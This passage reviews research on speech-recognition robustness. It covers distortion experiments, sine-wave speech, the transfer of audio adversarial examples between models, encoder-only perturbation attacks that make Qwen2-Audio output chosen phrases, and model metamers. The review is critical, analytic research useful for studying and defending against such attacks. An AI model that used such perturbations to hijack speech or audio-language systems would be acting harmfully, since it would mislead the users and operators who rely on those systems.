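In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues tested whether speech recognisers depend on parts of the sound that people don't need. They split each recording into simple components, removed the weakest and rebuilt the sound from the rest. The components were sine waves in one version of the experiment and patterns calculated from the recording itself in another.

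The researchers tried this on the 1,000 most common English words with five recognisers, including two Google services. Every recogniser eventually got at least 85% of the words wrong at levels of distortion the researchers considered understandable. They judged this with a formula, setting the limit at the damage an ordinary mobile-phone connection does to a waveform, but raw differences between waveforms are a poor guide to what people hear.

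The researchers removed faint components from a single phoneme in whole sentences. The phoneme lasted 31 milliseconds on average, but the effect often spread to the words that followed. On a scale where 1 means two transcripts contain the same words, transcripts of the altered and original audio scored 0.78 for Google's standard service and 0.36 for Wit, a service from Facebook. The researchers attribute the spread to recognisers' use of earlier words to predict later ones, so some of the damage comes from text prediction rather than the features of the missing sound.

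When the components were sine waves, vowels were the most vulnerable phonemes on every recogniser. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the regular frequency patterns of vowels too exactly. With the other kind of component, all phonemes were about equally vulnerable, so the weakness on vowels depends partly on how the experimenter divides up the sound.

Adding white noise was less effective. It made Google's service mishear only 35 of 100 single words, even though it reduced the speech to 1.06 on a standard 1-to-5 scale of telephone sound quality. The comparison is loose because the researchers give no such score for the recordings with components removed.

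In the listening test, 61 people in the United States took an automated phone call and wrote down a recorded conversation of about a minute, parts of which were altered. Their mean accuracy was 98% on the unaltered parts and 90% on the altered ones. Abdullah and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept a difference as real only if its p-value was below 0.01. The p-value was 0.024, so they reported no significant difference. But if the alteration had no effect, a gap this large would turn up in only about one study in 42. By the more common limit of 0.05, the same data show that the alteration made the speech slightly harder to follow. The published scores are also slightly inconsistent. All 61 listeners got the woman's altered words right and 56 got the man's right, which averages 96%, not 90%.

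On either figure, most people understood the altered speech. They had some help from context, because the conversation contained easily guessed stock phrases such as "How are you?", while the recognisers' main test used single words.

The results support the idea that these recognisers relied on faint components that people can largely do without. Eisenhofer and colleagues had found a much smaller effect when they removed only what their formulas counted as inaudible. The components that Abdullah and colleagues removed were weak but not necessarily inaudible, so their listeners may well have heard the loss and still understood the speech. A typical front end gives extra weight to faint energy, which may explain some of the recognisers' errors. All the recognisers date from 2019 or earlier.

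### Speech played over its own reversal

In *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021), Tay, Ng and colleagues overlaid each recording with a copy of itself played backwards. The reversed copy keeps the voice and the overall mix of frequencies but has no words. Seven people and five recognisers transcribed the combined recordings. The table gives their word error rates.

| Reversed copy | People | DeepSpeech | wav2letter | Kaldi | Sphinx | Julius |
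|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 13% | 16% | 32% | 35% | 76% |
| 15 dB weaker than the speech | 10% | 35% | 26% | 48% | 68% | 78% |
| 10 dB weaker | 28% | 63% | 42% | 62% | 94% | 85% |
| 5 dB weaker | 36% | 82% | 65% | 77% | 102% | 93% |
| Equally strong | 77% | 103% | 87% | 90% | 126% | 99% |

People did better than every recogniser in every row, even with clean speech. The second row is the most useful because people made hardly more mistakes than with clean speech, while DeepSpeech made nearly three times as many. When the reversed copy was as strong as the speech, people missed most of the words too. Julius got three quarters of the words wrong even on clean speech, so its results mean little.

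The figures for people are tentative because each seems to come from one person. There were seven types of clip, and each of the seven annotators transcribed 34 clips of a single type. The steady rise down the "People" column could partly reflect which annotator got which type.

Tay and colleagues call these recordings adversarial examples, but nobody tailored the added sound to any recogniser, and another person talking nearby would probably have had a similar effect. The study mainly shows that recognisers of the time were worse than people at separating speech from speech-like noise. It reveals little about which features the recognisers used.

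### Speech made of three whistles

Sine-wave speech is a much harsher distortion. Each vowel has a few loud frequency bands called formants, which come from resonances in the throat and mouth and move as the speaker's mouth changes shape. To make sine-wave speech, a researcher measures the formants throughout a recording and replaces each with a single pure tone:

s(t) = a₁(t) × sin φ₁(t) + a₂(t) × sin φ₂(t) + a₃(t) × sin φ₃(t)

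Here a₁(t) is the strength of the first formant at time t, and the phase φ₁(t) advances at that formant's frequency. In the textbook recording of "she just had a baby", the vowel of "had" would become three whistles near 930, 1,860 and 3,020 Hz. The buzz of the voice and the hiss of consonants such as "s" disappear.

Remez, Rubin and colleagues (1981), in *Speech perception without traditional speech cues*, reported that listeners could identify a sentence from three such tones, even though the tones obviously didn't sound like a natural voice. They concluded that the way the tones change over time is enough to convey the words. On a later demonstration page, *Demos*, Rubin, Remez and Pardo say that no acoustic elements are essential for perceiving speech.

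It is surprising that the tones sound like one voice, because general theories of hearing hold that people group sounds by simple rules of similarity and continuity. Remez, Rubin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Perceptual Organization of Speech*, argue that speech often breaks these rules and people still hear it as one voice, and they used sine-wave sentences to show this.

But people don't follow sine-wave speech automatically. In *An Introduction to Sine-Wave Speech*, Davis says most newcomers hear whistles or science-fiction noises. If they then hear the original recording and go back to the whistles, the sentence becomes fully intelligible. Knowing the answer could explain that, but Davis also describes a slower kind of learning, in which people who have heard several examples get better at understanding new sentences the first time. *Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated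 with spontaneous but not directed modulation* reports that people typically need to hear two or three sample sentences. In a study described in *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Speech Perception*, 16 young adults understood about 87% of the key words in simple everyday sentences after very little training.

### Classic listening experiments on recognisers

Psychologists have distorted speech in systematic ways since at least 1950 to find out what listeners need to understand it. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) gave the same kinds of distorted speech to four neural recognisers, including DeepSpeech and wav2vec 2.0. They compared the shapes of the resulting curves with those in published human data, checking, for example, whether errors fell and then rose again as a distortion grew stronger. Comparing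 shapes avoids overemphasising small differences in accuracy, but relies more on the researchers' judgement than a numerical measure would.

| Distortion | People, in earlier studies | The four recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble the sound within short windows | Understanding drops quickly as the windows get longer | Same pattern, with speech unrecognisable at about 2 milliseconds |
| Play each short window backwards | Perfect understanding at 5 to 50 milliseconds, some beyond 100 | Much the same curve |
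| Speed speech up or slow it down | Both hurt, speeding up more | Same pattern |
| Blur it into a mosaic of time and frequency | Easier to follow than reversed windows of the same length | Same advantage |
| Keep only the slow changes in loudness within each frequency band | More bands help | Same pattern |
| Replace half the speech with short stretches of noise or silence | Good understanding at some lengths, poor at others | Recognisers differ, with wav2vec 2.0 closest to people |
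| Speed speech up, then insert silences | Silences restore understanding | Silences make all four worse |

The agreement in the first five rows is striking because nobody had trained the recognisers to tolerate these distortions, but people and machines may still use different features. Adolfi and colleagues point out that if the information about words sits at particular time scales in the signal, destroying it there will make words harder to recognise for any listener that uses it, however that listener works.

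The results for interrupted speech were more mixed. When bursts of noise or silence replace half of a recording, people follow it well if the bursts last roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, probably because they still hear part of nearly every speech sound. Some recognisers did worst with noise bursts of around 100 milliseconds and improved only when the bursts were shorter. Even wav2vec 2.0 matched the shape of the human curve better than it matched the human scores.

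The recognisers failed most clearly on the last distortion, which researchers call repackaging. For example, every 250 milliseconds of speech is sped up to last 125, which makes it hard to follow, and 125 milliseconds of silence is added after each piece. The sentence then takes as long as the original, but the speech within each piece is still twice as fast, and the silences add no information about the words. Yet people understand it much better than the same fast speech without the gaps. They do best when the silences make up for the lost time, and worse when the silences are longer. None of the four recognisers showed this improvement at any combination of speed and silence that the researchers tried.

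Theories differ on why the silences help people. One is that they restore the spacing of landmarks such as the starts of syllables, and another is that they let the speech line up with rhythms of brain activity. A third is that the ear analyses speech over short and long stretches at once, so the long stretches can help when the short ones are damaged. According to Adolfi and colleagues, all of these involve mechanisms the recognisers lack.

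### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies report much larger gaps between people and machines. *Moravec's Paradox* (Noever and McKee, 2025) tested how well seven systems transcribed 131 difficult clips, including overlapping voices, heavy noise and distorted speech. The best system, GPT-4o's audio model, got 9 right (6.9%), while people averaged 52%.

The human average comes from only nine volunteers, who scored between 30% and 83% and appear to have heard 23 challenges each, not all 131. Noever and McKee elsewhere describe human performance as near-perfect, which contradicts a score of 52%. Two of the seven systems got nothing right, but they may have failed to run, since the paper lists 262 "tests with errors", exactly twice 131. Most of the others were versions of Whisper, some very small, so the results reflect an older generation of recognisers.

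*Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses sine-wave speech to build an audio CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. The user hears a clean recording and then picks the sine-wave clip that contains the same words. The researchers compared this with existing audio CAPTCHAs, using 30 challenges of each type. They tested three audio language models and two versions of GPT-4o's transcription model, each with two kinds of prompt. For the transcription models, GPT-4o worked out the answer from the transcript.

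| Challenge | Solved by the machines | Solved by people at the first try |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken numbers without noise (Geetest) | 93–100% | 100% |
| Distorted speech in noise (Google) | 70–97% | 23% |
| Simulated telephone speech | 3–30% | 23% |
| Sine-wave speech after a clean recording | 0% | 100% |
| Sine-wave speech alone | Not tested | 0% |

The human scores understate how well each person did, because a challenge counted as solved at the first try only if all three people who tried it succeeded. If they succeeded independently, the 23% score for Google's test would mean that each person had about a 62% chance. Most of the machines still did better than that on noisy speech.

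The contrast between 0% and 100% on sine-wave speech is weaker evidence about hearing than it seems, because people had just heard the sentence clearly, which is what makes the whistles intelligible. Without the clean recording, at least one of the three listeners needed more than three tries on 29 of the 30 challenges, so people who hear only the whistles also struggle, at least at first.

The machines' score of zero is also odd. Ten combinations of model and prompt made 300 attempts in total, and guessing at random would have been right about 30 times even with ten possible answers. The machines may therefore have had trouble with the format of the task as well as the sound. The clips did contain usable information. A simple program that compared loudness, without recognising any speech, solved every challenge until Ding and colleagues added a step to remove that cue.

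Neither study tested systems from 2026, so the scores do not show whether the newest models can follow sine-wave speech. Ding and colleagues also did not test models trained on speech of this kind, and they accept that such models might defeat their CAPTCHA.

### Different features or unfamiliar sounds

A recogniser may fail on distorted speech because it relies on features that people don't use, or because its training included nothing like those sounds. These explanations overlap, since training determines which features a recogniser learns, but they predict different results. If the recogniser only lacks exposure, a little training on the distorted speech should be enough, because the features it already uses would still distinguish the words.

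Several results suggest that the speech a system is trained on affects how well it copes with distortion. Google's service for phone calls, trained on call recordings, withstood the removal of faint components better than its standard service, although the two may differ in other ways. Abdullah and colleagues also trained small models to recognise ten words from speech with its faint components removed. These models became less sensitive to the removal, but their accuracy on ordinary speech fell from 85% to 78.6% with the mildest treatment and 37.8% with the harshest. If they were trained only on altered speech, as the description suggests, ordinary speech was unfamiliar to them. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a small experiment.

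People also need exposure, but very little. *Intelligibility improves perception of timing changes in speech* reports that training quickly and dramatically changes how well people understand sine-wave speech. Someone who adapts after two or three sentences has hardly had time to learn new features. More likely, they were already tracking something that survives the distortion, such as formant movement, and only had to start treating the whistles as speech.

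Adolfi and colleagues argue that new training methods or bigger models would not fix the failure on repackaged speech, and that recognisers need a different design. Their experiment can't establish this, because the four recognisers they tested differed in design but had all learned from the same collection of recorded audiobooks. The failure they share could come from that training as easily as from a missing mechanism. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also have to vary the training material while keeping the design fixed.

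A fairer comparison with people would give a recogniser a few sentences of sine-wave speech and then test it on new ones. If it improved as fast as people do, its existing features were probably adequate. If it needed thousands of examples, that would suggest different features, although it could also mean that recognisers learn more slowly. Researchers could reduce that doubt by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the part that turns its output into text. Success would show that the encoder had preserved the information needed to identify the words, and failure would suggest that it had not.

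A more specific test for repackaged speech is to train a recogniser on one speed with one length of silence, then try others. If it has only become familiar with that sound, it should do best with the length of silence it was trained on. People do best when the silences restore the original pace, so a recogniser that has acquired something like the human mechanism should do so too, even at speeds it was not trained on.

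## Tests of whether attacks carry over from one model to another

An adversarial example built for one recogniser sometimes fools another. Researchers call this transfer, and it helps show where the features behind a recogniser's errors come from. A perturbation that works only on the model it was built for may exploit an accident of that model's training. If it also fools models that other people trained separately, those models probably share something, perhaps a pattern they all learned from recorded speech.

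### Features that predict well and break easily

The best-known theory of what such models share comes from research on images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that classifiers are easy to fool because they learn non-robust features, which predict the right answer but are easily reversed.

Their definitions use a task with two possible answers, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The feature is useful if

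average of y × f(x) > 0

which means that it tends to point to the right answer. It is robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set:

average of [lowest value of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

A made-up example shows how a feature can do this. Suppose that the right answer, y, is either +1 or −1, and that an input consists of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.03 × y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single number matches y only 51% of the time, but the sign of the sum matches it 99.9% of the time. If 0.06 is subtracted from every number in an input whose right answer is +1, the sum gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time, even though the change is small (the signal-to-noise ratio is about 24 dB). Ordinary training does not discourage the use of such a feature, because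 it rewards only correct predictions on unaltered data.

To test whether real pictures contain features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues gave each picture in a training set a new label, usually a wrong one, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier agreed with that label. A person would see, for example, a clear photograph of a dog labeled "cat". The researchers then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

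| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would give 10%. The last row is the most convincing because its labels followed a fixed rule, under which every dog might carry the label "cat". A classifier that relied on what people see would then call normal dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. This one scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

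The researchers also built pictures that contained mainly the features used by a robust classifier. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that was much harder to fool, which suggests that the weakness to attacks comes partly from the data.

The theory predicts transfer because the fragile patterns are in the data. Models that learn from similar data should pick up similar patterns, and a perturbation that reverses one of them should fool every model that uses it. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on the wrongly labelled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

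Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples don't fit the theory and can have other causes. They cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer between models and from which a new classifier can't learn anything useful.

They also call the fragile features incomprehensible to people, which may be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper that largely accepts their account, describes an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. As with hidden voice commands, people may pick up more when they choose an answer than when they say what they perceive.

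### Whole sentences rarely transfer

Early results on speech seemed to contradict the theory. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) found that targeted attacks on DeepSpeech never transferred, whichever part of the recogniser the researchers changed. Earlier work had also found that targeted attacks did not transfer between recognisers trained with the same settings and data. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) also reported limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a newer design.

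To find out why, Abdullah and colleagues built a recogniser of spoken numbers from one to nine, simple enough for some attacks to transfer. They trained five copies in the same way. A perturbation that made one copy output a chosen wrong number made another copy output the same number 42% of the time. They then changed one thing at a time and retrained the copies.

| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted attacks that transferred |
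|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten numbers instead of sound | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of a fixed summary of the mel spectrum | 60% |
| No recurrent network (one that carries information from frame to frame) | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of a letter for each frame | 99% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers in a row instead of one | 4% |

The last row helps to explain the failures on DeepSpeech. If each of four words had an independent 42% chance of transferring, all four would transfer together in

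0.42⁴ ≈ 3%

of cases, close to the 4% that the researchers measured. By the same reasoning, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. Two recognisers could therefore share many features and still almost never output the same chosen sentence. Real words in a sentence are not independent, but the calculation shows how little a score of 0% reveals about what the models have in common.

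The mel-spectrum result is harder to interpret. Abdullah and colleagues think the mel spectrum, a fixed summary of the audio, makes the recogniser more robust by smoothing its input. Another possibility is that some of the features the copies share lie in fine detail that the mel spectrum discards. People may not use that detail either, since the mel scale follows human hearing.

Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real recognisers would probably remain safe from this kind of transfer, because they need large vocabularies and long outputs to work. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) offers a different explanation for the earlier failures on DeepSpeech. It suggests that the perturbations were fitted too closely to one model, and that perturbations built to withstand noise transfer better. Its example is CommanderSong, whose altered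 songs also worked on a commercial recogniser from iFlytek. In 2025 Jin, Su and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, still described most audio adversarial examples as built on one model and unable to fool others.

### Recognisers that learn from sound before text

Attacks transferred much better between recognisers that had gone through self-supervised pretraining. In this stage, a network is trained on recordings without transcripts and learns to predict hidden parts of the sound. It then learns to output text. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are both trained this way.

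Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, used pretrained models to build targeted perturbations for 85 recordings, then tried the perturbations on 12 other recognisers. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 30 dB, so the recordings had about a thousand times the energy of the perturbations.

| Recognisers tested | Number | Match with the attacker's sentence | Word error rate, capped at 100% |
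|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on similar audiobook recordings | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Pretrained on other or more varied recordings | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The match is 100% minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence. Partly correct sentences count towards it, but they did not count in Abdullah and colleagues' measure, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Even so, an unrelated sentence would hardly ever match half of the attacker's words.

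The bottom row also shows the difference between targeted and untargeted transfer. Recognisers without pretraining almost never output the attacker's words, but they failed to transcribe most of the correct ones, even though three of the four made errors on only 2% to 4% of words in clean speech. The perturbations evidently affected these models too, though not precisely enough to produce the target.

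To check that pretraining was responsible, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without it, counting matching characters. Two random sentences score about 15% to 20% on this measure, so only higher scores indicate success. Perturbations built on well-trained pretrained versions scored 25% to 47% on other pretrained versions, but no more than about 11% on versions without pretraining. When neither version was pretrained, the scores were 19% and 23%, barely better than chance.

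The versions without pretraining were also less accurate, which could have affected the comparison, so the researchers included a pretrained version trained on only ten hours of transcribed speech. Its word error rate of 11.1% was close to the 11.3% of the smaller version without pretraining, but perturbations built on other pretrained versions scored about 43% on it. Lower accuracy therefore cannot explain the difference. Perturbations built on this weaker version transferred poorly to larger models, however, so pretraining alone is not enough to make perturbations transfer.

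Olivier and colleagues explain all this by the overlap between the features that different models learn. Speech is so redundant that people can follow it even when most frequencies are missing. A recogniser trained only to output text needs just some of the available features, so two recognisers may learn different ones. A model that has to predict the sound itself needs far more features, so two such models should overlap more. An attacker who wants to make a model output a whole sentence has to control many features at once and therefore needs a large overlap.

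They supported the last step with two smaller experiments. On images, they required a perturbation to control a classifier's second, third and later choices as well as its top one. As the number of controlled choices rose, the transfer rate fell from above 30% to about 10%, roughly the level of chance, while success on the original model stayed above 95%. On speech, they required only one extra word at the start of an otherwise correct transcript. These attacks transferred between small recognisers 18% of the time, compared with 0% for whole-sentence attacks in earlier work.

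The researchers did not measure the overlap itself, and other similarities could have contributed. The pretrained models had nearly the same design, and most had learned from similar audiobooks. Training data probably matters, as Ilyas and colleagues' theory predicts, but it does not explain all the results. WavLM, one of the two models with a match of about 20%, had learned from the same large audiobook collection as the models used to build the perturbations, along with other recordings. Its training also included removing noise from speech, which may have led it to use different features.

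Recent results on untargeted transfer are mixed. Xie and colleagues found that perturbations built for wav2vec 2.0 transferred to HuBERT but not to a small version of Whisper. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* transferred in the other direction, from a small Whisper model to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. It alters a self-supervised model's internal representation of the speech, so it may affect features that these recognisers share. The strongest evidence of transfer in current systems is Zhang and colleagues' 2026 test, in which perturbations built on other models greatly increased the errors of seven recognisers from several companies.

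### Copies and borrowed encoders

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser, which means continuing its training on their own recordings, and keep the new version private. Nafez and colleagues found that perturbations built on the public model still work on the private one. Averaged over four recognisers and three languages, the fine-tuned versions had a word error rate of 16.4% on clean speech and 92.6% on perturbed speech. The same perturbations gave the original public models an average rate of about 136%, so fine-tuning weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Models remained vulnerable even after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech.

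This is important for security but is a weak test of the theory, because a fine-tuned recogniser starts with all the parameters of the public model and so inherits its accidental quirks along with any features it learned from speech. Transfer between separately trained models is much better evidence that the training data causes it.

Systems can also share a component, as when audio-language models use a ready-made audio encoder, which they often do. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, built perturbations using only the encoder of Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model whose encoder comes from Whisper. Each perturbation was meant to produce one particular phrase, whatever recording it accompanied. They tested three phrases on three speech collections not used to build the perturbations. For two of the phrases, the full model output the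 exact words for an average of 91.5% and 92.6% of recordings. For the third, which contained a name, the average was 72.8%, counting alternative spellings of the name as correct. Random noise never produced any of the phrases.

The language model evidently did little to correct the encoder's output. When that output resembled what the encoder would produce for a different spoken phrase, the language model usually wrote that phrase. Ziv and colleagues ran no listening test, so they have no direct evidence of what people would hear.

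The perturbations were built on the tested model's own encoder, so the result does not show transfer between independent models either. Ziv and colleagues argue that other systems using the same public encoder would be at risk, but they tested only one system. Ma and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio with full access to its parameters, and they also left open how well their perturbations would work without that access.

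### Three explanations for the same errors

Researchers have attributed adversarial examples to shared non-robust features, to quirks of individual models, and to the geometry of inputs made of thousands of numbers. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Transfer between separately trained models | A new model trained only on perturbed, wrongly labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
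| Shared non-robust features | Common, especially if the training data is similar | Does well on normal inputs |
| Quirks of one model | Rare, except in copies of that model | Learns nothing useful |
| Geometry | Happens if the models draw similar boundaries between answers | No clear prediction |

Targeted attacks fail to transfer between near-identical versions of DeepSpeech, but this is weak evidence for quirks. An exact sentence is such a strict target that the attacks would probably fail to transfer even if the models shared many features. Quirks alone also cannot explain why the same perturbations make recognisers from different companies lose words, or why pretraining makes such a difference. Quirks probably do explain some perturbations, as Nakkiran's work shows for images, since nothing in a search with access to only one model favours features that other models share.

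According to the geometric explanation, tiny changes to thousands of samples can add up to a large change in a recogniser's output, as in the earlier weighted-sum calculation. This would make recognisers easy to fool even if every feature they used were meaningful to people. But it does not alone explain why two models would make the same mistake.

A universal perturbation is a single sound that can be added unchanged to many different recordings to alter their transcripts. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) built one for DeepSpeech whose peak was on average about 32 dB below the recording's. It changed at least half the characters in the transcripts of 89% of new recordings. Random noise with the same peak was much less effective. The researchers conclude that the boundaries between DeepSpeech's possible outputs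 run in similar directions around different recordings, so the same perturbation crosses many of them.

Neekhara and colleagues also tried their DeepSpeech perturbation on a recogniser of a different design, based on WaveNet, and it worked on 42% of recordings. A perturbation about 2.5 dB louder worked on 63%, while the success rate on DeepSpeech stayed almost the same. Some of the effect on the second recogniser may therefore have come from the loudness of the added sound rather than its pattern. Testing that recogniser with random noise would have settled the matter, but they report no such test.

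Universal perturbations fit the theory of non-robust features equally well. If a recogniser treats a faint pattern as a sign of a particular speech sound, adding that pattern should mislead it whatever the person is saying. The two explanations also overlap in Ilyas and colleagues' mathematics. In a simple case with two groups of data points, they prove that a classifier is vulnerable when the measure used to limit the perturbation doesn't match the natural spread of the data. A change can be small by that measure but large compared with a feature's normal variation. In speech, this could happen in a faint frequency band that hardly varies between recordings. A little added energy there would hardly affect the signal-to-noise ratio, but it could be far outside the range the recogniser normally receives.

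The geometry of a model's decision boundary may also determine whether a perturbation contains useful patterns. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020), a study of images, argues that perturbations are more random and less related to the real data when a classifier shifts gradually between answers than when it switches abruptly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

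The results on speech suggest that some perturbations exploit features that recognisers share, while others depend on one model. Pretraining on sound seems to increase the overlap between models. These results concern excess sensitivity. Models may share fewer of their excess invariances, since many of the invariances that model metamers reveal are specific to one model.

### The missing experiment on sound

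Transfer shows that models share a weakness, but not that the weakness comes from features that help them recognise normal speech. Ilyas and colleagues tested the equivalent idea directly for images, using wrongly labelled pictures, but nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on audio. The claim that speech recognisers rely on non-robust features, in the strict sense Ilyas and colleagues use, is therefore still an inference from images.

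A collection of single spoken commands would allow a close comparison with pictures, because each clip also has one label. If a new model learned from perturbed, wrongly labelled clips and then recognised normal ones, the perturbations would have to contain real clues to the words. Listeners would also have to confirm that they still heard the original commands in the perturbed clips. If the new model did no better than chance, the perturbations would more likely reflect quirks of the model they were made to fool.

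The closest published work resembles Ilyas and colleagues' reverse experiment, which removed fragile features from the training pictures. In *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021) trained a small recogniser of spoken digits on recordings without frequencies above about 7,000 Hz. With the test recordings filtered in the same way, its word error rate on clean speech was 0.80%, compared with 0.79% for the ordinary recogniser. But the attacks succeeded much less often, with the error rate measured against the attacker's text rising from 10.5% to 44.3%. Part of their effect had evidently come from a narrow band of frequencies that the recogniser didn't need.

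When Pizarro and colleagues gave the same recogniser unfiltered recordings, the rate was only 11.8%, so training on filtered speech alone had given it almost no protection. But training alone did make Ilyas and colleagues' classifier more robust. This may be because the researchers chose what to remove in different ways. Pizarro and colleagues used a fixed frequency limit, which leaves any fragile features below 7,000 Hz in place, while Ilyas and colleagues kept the features that an already robust model relied on.

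## Experiments with sounds matched inside the model

The transfer experiments concern excess sensitivity. Model metamers test for the opposite fault, excess invariance, by finding sounds that a model treats as the same and checking whether people do too. A model metamer is a synthetic sound that produces nearly the same activations (the numbers that a network's units output) as a natural recording at some stage of the network. The term comes from the study of colour, where metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical because the eye responds to them in the same way.

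### Building a metamer

To build one, Feather and colleagues fed a recording of a spoken word into a network and stored the activations at one stage. They then fed in faint white noise and compared its activations at that stage with the stored ones:

mismatch = |A − A′| / |A|

A is the list of activations for the recording, A′ is the list for the noise, and the bars mean the length of a list treated as a vector. A computer calculated how to change the noise to reduce the mismatch slightly, made the change, and repeated both steps 24,000 times. The network's parameters stayed fixed.

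Unlike Carlini and Wagner's search, which changed the output while keeping the sound nearly the same, this search keeps the activations nearly the same and puts no limit on how different the sound may be. It isn't biased toward speech or noise, so any resemblance between the finished metamer and the original word has to come from what the network's activations encode at that stage.

Matching one stage also matches all the later ones, because each stage of these networks computes its activations only from those of the stage before:

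aₖ₊₁ = g(aₖ)

If two sounds give the same aₖ, they must also give the same aₖ₊₁, and so on up to the word that the network outputs. The two sounds may still differ at earlier stages, because a network can discard differences along the way. Many networks, for instance, replace every negative number with zero at certain points, so −2 and −7 both become 0 and the difference between them is lost to later stages. Some networks have connections that skip stages and could carry a difference past the matched stage, so the researchers used only the points where all the branches had rejoined.

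If Mₖ(x) is the set of all metamers of recording x at stage k, these sets can only grow from one stage to the next:

M₁(x) ⊆ M₂(x) ⊆ M₃(x) ⊆ …

The set has to grow somewhat, because a network that recognises words must produce the same output for many different recordings of a word. The test is whether the set grows to include sounds in which people no longer hear that word.

The classic test for metamers is whether people find two stimuli identical. That would be too strict for a network trained only on words, so Feather and colleagues asked listeners to name the word instead. A network that fails this easier test also fails the classic one, because a person who recognises the word in the recording but not in the metamer can tell the two apart.

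### Two networks trained on spoken words

*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) used an early version of the method. For both images and speech, people recognised metamers from a network's early layers but not from its deeper ones. The 2023 study used more networks, two of which were trained to recognise words. One had nine stages, and the other was a much deeper design borrowed from image recognition. The input to both was a cochleagram, a time-frequency picture of sound computed with filters modelled on the inner ear, so it already imitated human hearing to some extent.

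The researchers made metamers of 400 two-second clips of speech. Twenty people listened online and named the word in the middle of each clip, choosing from 793 words. Each person heard only one version of a clip, either the natural recording or a metamer, because hearing the original first can make distorted speech intelligible, as it does with sine-wave speech. The researchers also checked that people were wearing headphones and gave them a practice session that included metamers. On natural speech, the online listeners did about as well as people in an earlier laboratory experiment, who identified about 86% of the words.

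Metamers from early stages were close to the original recordings, and people could recognise them. People's recognition of late-stage metamers fell sharply towards chance for both networks, while the networks still recognised them as well as natural speech. The late-stage metamers sounded like noise to the researchers. Feather told MIT News that these metamers have no features a person could use to identify a word.

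That may be too strong for the sounds. Lepori and Firestone's objection to transcription tests applies here, because picking one word out of 793 is almost as demanding as writing down what one hears. A listener who catches only a vowel will usually get the answer wrong. Feather and colleagues checked whether people made consistent mistakes on late-stage picture metamers, as they would if they picked up partial clues, and found no reliable pattern. A two-option test on the audio metamers could show whether listeners pick up partial clues that their scores miss.

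Both networks are old, and they choose one word from a fixed list instead of transcribing sentences. The later metamer studies described below all used images, so they don't show how a recogniser from 2026 would perform.

Part of the problem in the early networks came from aliasing. Networks usually shrink their data from stage to stage by keeping fewer samples, and many do this without first smoothing out the fast fluctuations. If a stage keeps 100 samples a second, a fluctuation at 70 Hz then produces the same samples as one at 30 Hz, so the network confuses sounds for reasons unrelated to words. When the 2019 team reduced aliasing in their audio networks, people recognised the metamers better but still couldn't recognise those from the deepest layers.

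### How good the match was

The search never produces a perfect match, and researchers could learn little about the network from a metamer that matched the original badly. Feather and colleagues therefore kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. First, its activations had to resemble the original's more closely, on three measures, than would be expected from a million pairs of randomly chosen clips. Second, the network had to give it the same label as the original, out of 794 (the 793 words and a "null" label). The first check is fairly lenient, but the researchers report that the correlations were typically close to 1. In the image networks, the small differences in match quality did not predict how well people recognised the metamers.

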